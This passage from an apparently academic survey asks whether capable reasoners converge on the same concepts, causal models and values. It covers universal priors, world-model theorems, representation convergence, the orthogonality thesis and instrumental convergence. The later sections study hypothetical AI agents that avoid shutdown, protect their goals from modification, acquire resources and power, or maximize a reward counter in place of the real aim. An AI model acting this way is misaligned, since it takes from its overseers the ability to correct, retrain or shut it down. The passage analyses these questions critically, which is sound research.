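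The proof of convergence requires only that the reasoner give the true source some weight. A reasoner could prefer longer programs to shorter ones throughout the first trillion on its list, and its predictions would still converge, though perhaps after many more errors. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true source is on the list, and a preference for simpler programs does not strengthen it.

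This does little to weaken Minsky's claim directly, because he claimed that searchers find simple ideas sooner, not that such ideas are more likely to be true. But it removes one reason to expect agreement, since two reasoners could both be reliable and still rank ideas very differently. Sterkenburg adds in his 2026 chapter that any prediction method a program can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, if we choose the right machine and the right limits on computation. We therefore learn almost nothing about what two reasoners have in common from knowing that both approximate Solomonoff's ideal.

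### Languages that a reasoner could afford

Müller's bad machine has to store its million random digits. The mathematics ignores this storage, but an animal or an engineer would need memory and materials for it. A reasoner short of both would not carry a large built-in structure unless it was useful. A language in which the shortest program for counting was 300 bits longer than in our ordinary languages would also need at least 300 bits to imitate them, so it could make many other ideas harder to find. A reasoner using such a language would probably be too slow to qualify as intelligent in Minsky's sense.

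So physics and evolution probably eliminate the worst cases, but not languages with different useful functions built in. Bauwens and colleagues show how to add perhaps a hundred chosen functions to a universal language so that applying any of them takes only ten bits. Other programs become at most ten bits longer, which slows a Levin search for them about a thousandfold. Two lineages with different histories could make this trade for different functions, much like Solomonoff's searchers with their stored solutions.

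Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate one another with short programs. This excludes Müller's bad machine, because an ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate it. Leike and Hutter object that testing candidates against a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. Their figures also suggest that two agents can act differently even if their machines can imitate each other with short programs. The machine that produces a dogmatic prior with a reward threshold of about one in a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate it, the program has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which is a short description if the policy is to do nothing.

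In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter suggest thinking about codes instead of machines. They show that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding the machines it imitates, and they think it is easier to argue that a code is natural. They may be right, but strokes and binary are both natural ways to write numbers, and the surveys of small machines produced different results for the two.

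We could also decline to draw conclusions where the choice of universal machine matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to algorithmic idealism, a theory that uses the same kind of prior. The paper counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it is the same for every universal machine. This rule is sensible, and most mathematicians in the field already work this way. But it excludes claims about which of two very short programs comes first, including Minsky's claim about counting.

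### The observer as the machine

According to Standish in *Why Occam's Razor*, the physicist Max Tegmark has made a stronger claim than Minsky's. Tegmark holds that all self-aware beings should be able to uncover at least the most basic mathematical structures that humans have found, and that humans are unlikely to have missed any that are equally basic. The first part is plausible, but beings able to discover these structures might not do so. The second part is hard to check because people had examined few of the simple axiom systems before computers began to search them.

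In his own argument, Standish assumes that every infinite string of bits exists and that none is more likely than another. An observer reads a string from the beginning, attaches a meaning to it after some finite number of bits, and ignores the rest. If ten bits are enough to fix a meaning, one string in 1,024 has it, but if it takes 30 bits, only about one in a billion does. An observer should therefore expect to find itself in one of the simplest worlds in which it could exist. Occam's razor then follows from the observer's own limits, and no outside machine has to define what is simple.

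This argument depends on some large assumptions, including that observers should reason as if their world had been picked at random from all possible worlds. Even if we grant these assumptions, the probabilities depend on how the observer attaches meanings. Two observers who do this differently will each find their own world simple, but the argument gives no reason to think they will find the same things simple.

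Standish offers one reason why evolved observers might interpret data in similar ways. An animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock, quickly and from imperfect data, so its interpretation has to stay the same when a few bits are wrong. One wrong bit in a Turing machine's input usually leads to a completely different result. Artificial neural networks, whose design drew on the brain, cope much better with noise. If evolved minds tolerate noise in the same way, program length on a Turing machine may be a poor guide to what they find simple. A Turing machine needs different programs for a plain counter and one with a single exception at 139, but a mind that tolerates errors might treat the exception as noise and learn the plain counter from the output of either.

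## Whether capable agents must represent the same causes and structures

Reasoners who write their rules in different languages might still need the same information. Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems about what a successful agent must contain, whatever language it uses. These theorems offer a way to test Minsky's claim that every intelligence needs an idea of causes to predict the effects of its actions.

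### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

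Suppose a keeper has to open a barn's vent in dry weather and shut it in damp weather to keep the grain from going moldy. A keeper who sometimes opens the vent in damp weather gets a mixture of sound and moldy grain. Producing the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this keeper isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If several responses do, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions follow from the system's states by a fixed rule.

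The theorem shows much less than the claim it is often cited to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. It counts even a rule that gives the same response to every state as a model. If a better roof kept the grain sound with the vent shut in all weathers, "always shut" would be optimal and would count as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Nor does low entropy guarantee success. A keeper who shut the vent in dry weather and opened it in damp weather would ruin the grain every time, and the entropy would again be zero. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem's premises are also very unlikely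 to hold in real-world settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every regulator, but they had to weaken what "having a model" means. It means only that an observer can describe the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently, which is always possible for a good regulator. By this standard even a doorstop has a model. Its only belief, which never changes, is that the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open. Describing a detective this way would be more informative, because a detective's beliefs would change with each clue.

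John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions that do force a regulator to keep a model. The regulator gets its information in two rounds. It has to choose what to store after the first round, before the second reveals which decision it faces. Suppose a keeper inspects the barn in autumn and learns only in winter whether the decision is how much to eat, whether to lend ten sacks, or whether to set traps. To store as little as possible, the keeper should treat two inspection results as the same whenever they support the same beliefs about the barn. If they support different beliefs, and some winter decision has a different best choice for each, the keeper's memory has to distinguish them. When such a decision exists for every pair of different beliefs, the smallest sufficient memory encodes exactly the keeper's probabilities for the possible states of the barn.

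This is close to Minsky's reasoning because it also assumes scarce memory. But the proof only covers a reasoner that decides perfectly and uses the least memory that allows it to. A reasoner with less memory has to drop some distinctions, and the proof doesn't show which ones.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its surroundings change. They describe the surroundings as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and consider changes that fix or shift the values of those variables. The agent knows which change has happened but can't retrain. They proved that anyone who knew the agent's best decisions under all such changes could reconstruct every part of the network that affects what the agent wants.

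For example, suppose a keeper can store ten sacks in a pit or a loft. The pit saves all ten if the ground stays dry and none if it doesn't, while the loft always saves six. The pit is better if the chance of dry ground is above 0.6. An observer knows these payoffs but not p, the chance of dry ground. The observer tells the keeper that someone will soak the ground with probability q, and raises q until the keeper switches to the loft. If this happens at q = 0.25, then 0.75 × p = 0.6, so p is 0.8. The observer then announces that it will certainly rain. The keeper now prefers the loft, and returns to the pit only when the chance that someone will keep the ground dry reaches 0.2. If r is the chance of dry ground in the rain, then 0.2 + 0.8 × r = 0.6, so r is 0.5. Forcing it to rain lowered the chance of dry ground from 0.8 to 0.5, so rain must affect the ground.

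If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities are off by an amount proportional to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables, as the keeper's choice of a pit doesn't affect the rain. It excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of the results and not their average. A more demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every variable, including those it can't see, and it's hard to think of an animal that does. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal less causal knowledge.

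The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply in *General agents contain world models* with a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another doesn't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent's probability of achieving each goal is assumed to be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

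An observer can find out how likely a push is to open a stuck latch by giving the agent an either-or goal. Before pushing the latch ten times, the agent must signal a bet that at most r pushes will work or that more than r will. If each push works with probability 0.7, the chance that at most six will work is 0.35, and the chance for at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more" when r is 6 and on "at most" when r is 7. The observer can calculate from this switch that each push opens the latch with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 1,000 pushes, the range would be about a thousandth wide.

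For imperfect agents, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure. When n is 10,001, P can be estimated to within about 0.02 even from an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to P. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, it can be almost five times as large as P, so an agent can be quite competent without knowing how likely a rare disaster is.

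Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Brooks was right, however, about agents concerned only with the next step, which Richens and colleagues proved need no world model. Such an agent can identify the action most likely to work without estimating its chance of success.

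The observer recovers the chance that each action leads to each result, which is very close to what Minsky meant by a cause. It doesn't recover causal links between things that change at the same moment. If damp and mold always appear together in a barn, an agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which causes the other. The agent needs to know this only if a change in the surroundings might separate them.

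### What the theorems leave open

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. But neither version shows what form the agent's knowledge takes. The observer works only from the agent's choices, so the proofs show only that those choices determine a model. An observer could recover a model from a giant table that listed the right move for every goal and every history, even if the table contained nothing that looked like a cause.

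An agent with limited memory is unlikely to use such a table. The test environment has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, but the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of subgoals, according to Cifuentes. A table of answers would soon be too big for any physical memory. This is a good reason to expect the agent to store the answers in some compressed form, but not to expect any particular form. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses its model to plan. Their observer also starts with a list of the world's states, so the theorem can't show that every reasoner would divide the world into those states.

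Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, compares two reasoners' memories directly. The agents see only part of their environment, and they bet on what will happen if they take certain actions. Suppose a latch will open with probability 0.8 after one series of events and 0.2 after another. An agent that can't remember which series occurred has to bet the same way after both. It wins half its bets on average, when it could win 80 percent, so an agent that does nearly as well as possible must remember the difference. If two agents do well on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, then each agent's memory determines the other's. Nayebi ignores distinctions that matter only to bets at nearly even odds, since mistakes on those bets barely reduce how often an agent wins.

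Here a limit on memory makes two reasoners draw the same distinctions, but only if they face the same bets. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish two states if telling them apart never helps it meet its goals. The grain-keeper and the metal-rationing machine both need to know whether a store will last, so they should agree about that. But the keeper also has to recognize mold, and the machine has to recognize rust.

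The match also allows any relabeling, so two agents' memories can count as the same under the theorem even if one agent stores similar situations in similar ways and the other gives each situation an arbitrary code. Agents with different beliefs can also make the same bets. Nayebi describes two environments in which some of the probabilities differ but the best even-odds bets at a certain point are all the same, so an observer has to vary the odds to find out what an agent believes.

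### Natural latents

Real reasoners usually remember more than the minimum. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, therefore asked when a reasoner can be sure that its own concept will translate into another's, even if the other reasoner's model is much more detailed. A latent variable is a quantity that a reasoner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe, as we use temperature to explain readings on different thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. They define two conditions:

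- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent's value, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent meets both conditions, and the temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting them. Measuring any fairly large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in a distant one.

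If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob could use to explain the two observations, X₁ and X₂, must determine it. X₁ and X₂ each reveal the value of Alice's latent, so they have that information in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain that information too. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee. Suppose two barns have damp gauges that each read "wet" half the time and agree on three days in four. Alice explains the pattern with the first gauge's reading and Bob with the second's. Both latents satisfy mediation trivially, because someone who already knows one gauge's reading learns nothing more about it from the other gauge. Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but Alice's latent predicts Bob's correctly only three times in four. No natural latent exists here, because the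 gauges have nothing in common that can be determined with certainty from either one alone.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

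Natural latents should be common where many separate observations reveal the same fact. For example, glimpses of a sack from different sides all reveal its size. This fits Minsky's explanation of why minds have a concept of objects. Wentworth and Lorell also expect, but have not proved, that reasoners with limited capacity will favor natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that can explain how the observations are connected. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same two parts, which reasoners with different senses might not do.

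### Why simple structures keep appearing

Some evidence about which forms of knowledge a reasoner finds first comes from systems that search or learn without any instruction to prefer simplicity.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–Output Maps Are Strongly Biased Towards Simple Outputs*, derived an upper limit on the probability that a fixed process given random inputs will produce a particular output. The limit is 2^(−aK − b), where K is an estimate of the output's complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the process. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit about a thousandfold. A simple output depends on only a few bits of the input, so a larger share of random inputs will produce it, which resembles Standish's argument about observers. They found this bias towards simple outputs in RNA folding, a system of differential equations and a model of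 financial trading. The surveys of small Turing machines, in which leaving the tape unchanged was the most common function, fit the same pattern.

The process has to be fairly simple for this to work. Dingle and colleagues found no such bias in a process they built from a large table of random numbers. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so some simple outputs can still be rare.

In *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) looked for the same bias in evolution. In one simulation, genomes encoded square tiles that assembled themselves into flat shapes, and genomes were fittest if they produced shapes of 16 tiles, whatever their form. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only five have all the symmetries of a square. The populations evolved highly symmetric shapes far more often than they would have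 if every shape were equally likely. Johnston and colleagues found a similar bias toward simple forms in protein complexes, in RNA and in a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast.

Natural selection can act only on the variants that mutation produces. If mutation produces simple variants far more often, two lineages with no contact may both evolve the same simple form before a complicated rival appears. This supports Minsky's claim about the order in which evolving systems try things. But the evidence concerns molecules and shapes, and applying it to ideas such as cause or goal would be a large extrapolation.

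Neural networks are closer to minds because they learn. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks to answer yes or no to combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, nearly all of them complicated. Even before training, when their connection strengths were random, the networks usually computed simple functions. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the networks' bias toward simple ones was strong enough to cancel this growth.

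Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by starting them with larger connection strengths. These networks could still learn their training examples, but they predicted the remaining answers much less accurately when the true function was simple. So a learner doesn't have to favor simplicity, but one that doesn't will perform badly in a world with simple patterns. Both engineers and natural selection would therefore tend to favor learners with this bias. Those learners could still represent the patterns differently internally, because different networks can compute the same function.

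### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, training data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbors in a vision model's space and in a language model's space, then counted how many were the same.

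Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbors matched on average. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

These networks agreed more as they became larger and more capable, which is unexpected given Minsky's argument that scarcity leads minds to the same ideas. Huh and colleagues suggest that large networks can get close to the best solution, while small ones fall short of it in different ways. If so, some extra capacity helps reasoners converge, at least on matters more complicated than counting.

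Later studies narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. To correct for this, the researchers scrambled the pairing between two networks' items and used the similarity that remained as a baseline. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still had similar sets of near neighbors for each item, but the distances between those neighbors did not match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the neighbor measure.

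*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement on a larger scale by comparing each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes the result, larger models had more links in common, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be of similar length. Larger networks therefore seem to converge more on which things belong together than on how alike those things are.

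Even this agreement may be coarse. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbors falls sharply in larger test sets if the number of neighbors stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion to the set. Ten neighbors are about 1 percent of 1,024 items but only 0.001 percent of a million. So two models may both place a picture of a dog among other dogs but differ in which dogs they place closest to it.

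Matching neighbors also don't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light, we can't tell from those occasions alone whether the state means "horse" or "horse or cow in poor light". The same problem could arise for two networks that group the same pictures together. Testing how the networks use their representations in a task might help answer the question.

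### Networks that learned from the same people

These networks are not independent reasoners, which is a larger problem for Minsky's question. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and some also learn from human captions. A Wikipedia editor, for example, picks a picture because it shows what the caption describes. The networks might therefore agree because they learned human categories, just as Peano and Dedekind drew on the same mathematical tradition. Overlapping training data could also explain why large language models come to share some preferences.

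Shared data can't fully explain why networks favor simple functions, since networks with random connections already do so before training. But this bias doesn't show that networks would learn to group animals, tools or causes as people do.

Comparisons with brains avoid part of the problem. Nayebi cites studies that found similarities between artificial networks and brain areas for vision, hearing and movement, and between artificial agents and whole-brain recordings from larval zebrafish, which have learned nothing from human writing. However, researchers chose the networks, the tasks and the measure of similarity. Brain studies also often fit a mathematical map from the network's activity to the recordings, which can produce a match even when the two systems organize information quite differently.

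A better test would use data that nobody had selected. Researchers could leave microphones and cameras running on the same stretch of seabed, train one network only on the sound and another only on the video, and check whether the two networks grouped the same events together.

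## The view that useful tools converge and values stay free

A grain-keeper who thinks it has 90 sacks when it has 60 will run short whatever it wants the grain for. If it plans to feed its young, they go hungry before spring, and if it plans to burn the grain as an offering, the fire dies early. But a keeper who counts correctly and wants to burn the grain gets what it wants, and better counting wouldn't change its mind, even if its neighbors were appalled.

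Some people think that limited time and memory lead reasoners to the same tools but leave their values free to differ. They argue that a reasoner that miscounts fails by its own standard, whatever that is, while one with unusual final values fails only by someone else's. Some values do shorten an agent's life, as not minding starvation would, but an early death is a failure for the agent only if it wanted to live.

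### The same beliefs with opposite preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it possible to state this difference exactly. In the 1940s they proved a theorem about an agent who chooses among lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of a full store and a 30 percent chance of an empty one. They assumed that the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
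- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Such an agent always chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. As with the traveler, its preferences determine that function except for the zero point and the unit. The conditions rule out some combinations of preferences but allow any ranking of the final outcomes.

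Suppose one reasoner wants a barn to be full, and another wants it to be empty as an end in itself. They have the same evidence, use the same arithmetic, and agree on how likely each result is if they seal the barn or leave it open.

| | Full | Half full | Empty | Keeper's expected utility | Spoiler's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | | |
| Spoiler's utility | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | | |
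| Chances if sealed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Chances if open | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Both agents multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add the results. For the keeper, sealing the barn is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82, so it seals it. The spoiler leaves it open. Changing the zero point or unit can't turn one agent's utility function into the other's, because such changes never alter the order of the outcomes.

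Suppose both agents mix up the two rows of chances. The keeper then leaves the barn open, the spoiler seals it, and each loses 0.44 by its own utility function. The same factual error hurts both agents, although they want opposite things. If we instead swapped their utility functions and kept their beliefs correct, each would do what the other did before the swap, and neither would lose anything by its new utility function.

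Scarcity gives agents a reason to make their preferences consistent. A keeper who preferred wheat to barley, barley to rye and rye to wheat might give up a little grain in each trade and end up with the kind it started with, but less of it. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argues that systems which improve themselves will converge on a design derived from von Neumann's economics. But Bostrom notes that an agent who never expects to meet a bookie clever enough to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by having some, and saves the effort of correcting them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also skeptical that optimization must produce agents who maximize expected utility.

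AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, separates beliefs from aims in a similar way. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, and its simplicity prior favors short programs equally, whatever the reward is for. Two copies of AIXI could therefore share a standard of simplicity but have opposite aims, if one were rewarded for saving grain and the other for burning it.

Tools and values are less separate than they look. In an online draft of his paper, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximize a signal it receives, not the amount of something in the outside world, because its programs may describe that world in any terms. Armstrong accepted the correction and wrote about reward signals in the published version. If AIXI got its reward from a counter on the barn door, it would try to maximize the counter's reading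 rather than fill the barn.

An agent needs some concept of grain to want the grain itself. So if reasoners converged on concepts, they would also have a similar range of things they could want. But the keeper and the spoiler both have the concept of a full store and still disagree about whether the store should be full.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any final value can in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, because even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed for that understanding. Minsky also used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, so the definition is right for comparing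 the two, though a critic could complain that the thesis depends mostly on it.

Resource limits restrict the thesis a little. Armstrong excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. (He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent.) Bostrom adds that an agent may have reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. Scarcity therefore affects values directly, but only slightly, and it doesn't favor the keeper's aim over the spoiler's because both take up about the same space.

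Armstrong defends the thesis by describing how someone could obtain an agent with almost any goal, G. He first imagines a being like AIXI, with impossible amounts of computing power, that has to design a machine to pursue G in our world. If the being could succeed, such a machine is possible.

His next argument is about what people could build. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could build the roles of gunman and victim into one program, with a simple part that measures progress toward G and a clever part whose only goal is to avoid punishment.

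Armstrong's argument about oracles bears most directly on Minsky. An oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions, including questions about what an action would lead to. A designer could connect one to a human-level agent with goal G. The agent would ask about each possible action and choose the one that served G best. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligent system could pursue G has to explain why nobody could use a general skill at prediction to pursue it. So if all reasoners did converge on the same model of causes and effects, intelligence would be easier to combine with any goal, because the same model would be useful to everyone. The argument is weaker for subtle goals, because the agent has to recognize G in whatever the oracle describes, and a subtle goal is harder to recognize than a number of sacks.

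He also points out that designers with unusual goals would try to stop their machines from drifting toward anyone else's. If values always converged, all of these designers would have to fail, even those who anticipated the problem. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human for years and still only play chess, though this is weak evidence about general reasoners because the programs have no information about hunger.

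One commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that values might converge if agents need something like philosophical ability to improve themselves beyond a certain point, and if that ability also leads them to see some particular goal as the right one. For example, philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might eventually decide that every goal except pleasure and the avoidance of pain is arbitrary. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about philosophical ability to call this likely.

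Another commenter asked how a less arbitrary goal would help an agent achieve the goal it already has. Arbitrary beliefs make almost any goal harder to achieve, but a goal isn't harder to achieve just because it is arbitrary. This argument is weaker for creatures whose goals are unclear to begin with, as human goals may be, because they might use philosophy to decide what they want.

### Subgoals that serve many values

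Bostrom thinks an observer could predict some of a stranger's behavior even though final values can differ widely. Some subgoals would help agents with many different final values, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and lists five subgoals: surviving, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring more resources. For example, the spoiler has to survive to empty the barn, and it has to keep its present goal, because it wouldn't try to empty the barn if someone had persuaded it to like full barns.

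Omohundro had proposed a similar list earlier. In a 2007 paper, he derived four drives for self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he added that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

Minsky's list of what intelligent aliens should have in common overlaps with Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists. It includes economics, for allocating scarce resources; planning, for organizing work before filling in the details; and self-awareness, for looking after the problem-solver's own welfare. These correspond roughly to efficiency, better thinking and self-preservation. But Minsky's list is mostly ways to use what one already has, while Bostrom and Omohundro also expect agents to acquire more. Critics dispute this much more than they dispute planning.

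Both kinds of subgoal have exceptions. Bostrom observes that the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Intelligence uses resources, so a creature that no longer needs to navigate may do better with less of it.

The claim that agents will preserve their goals is also disputed. He allows that an agent might change a goal to win the trust of trading partners. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

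### How far the tools converge

A subgoal can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. A reasoner short of time and materials faces the same trade-off with most of the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

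Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter mathematically. They assume an agent that behaves optimally in a world with finitely many states, each of which gives some reward. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

In one of their examples, the agent can let itself be shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Each room has two states the agent can move between. It can stay in either state in the right room, but in only one of them in the left room. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. The right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.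 The left room has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

Turner and colleagues proved that this ordering doesn't depend on how likely each reward is. If you shuffle any list of rewards among the states in every possible way, going right is best in at least as many shuffles as going left, and going left is best in at least as many as shutting down. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), showed that an agent interested only in its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown in at least three-quarters of the shuffles. Shutdown is only one of four places where the agent can stay forever, so the highest of the four rewards lands on it a quarter of the time.

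The result depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave and does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favor going to Dreamland.

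We could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same and value them alike. But then we can't treat every shuffle as equally relevant, and the original argument against shutdown depends on doing that. A similar difficulty arose with universal machines, where what counted as simple depended on the language.

Gallow instead supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and two other biases. One of these favors choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can take one outcome for certain, or either of two gambles, each with even odds between two further outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, the certain outcome is the best choice about 37 percent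 of the time and each gamble about 32 percent. The certain outcome is best more often because a gamble's value is the average of two outcomes, which is less likely to be extremely high.

The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. If one door leads to two prizes and another to one, and the agent can keep only one prize, its favorite is behind the first door two times in three. These two biases can conflict, since a plan to gain power opens up more options but usually leaves more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger. He found no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

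Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, and also treats its utility function as random. He assumes that each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent prefers, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

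But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then there may be no answer to which position has more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position I, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In position II, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| | Position I | Position II |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
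| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, two worth 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent who is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers position I. An agent who is hard to please prefers position II. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. To make the prediction, we need to know something about what such agents tend to want.

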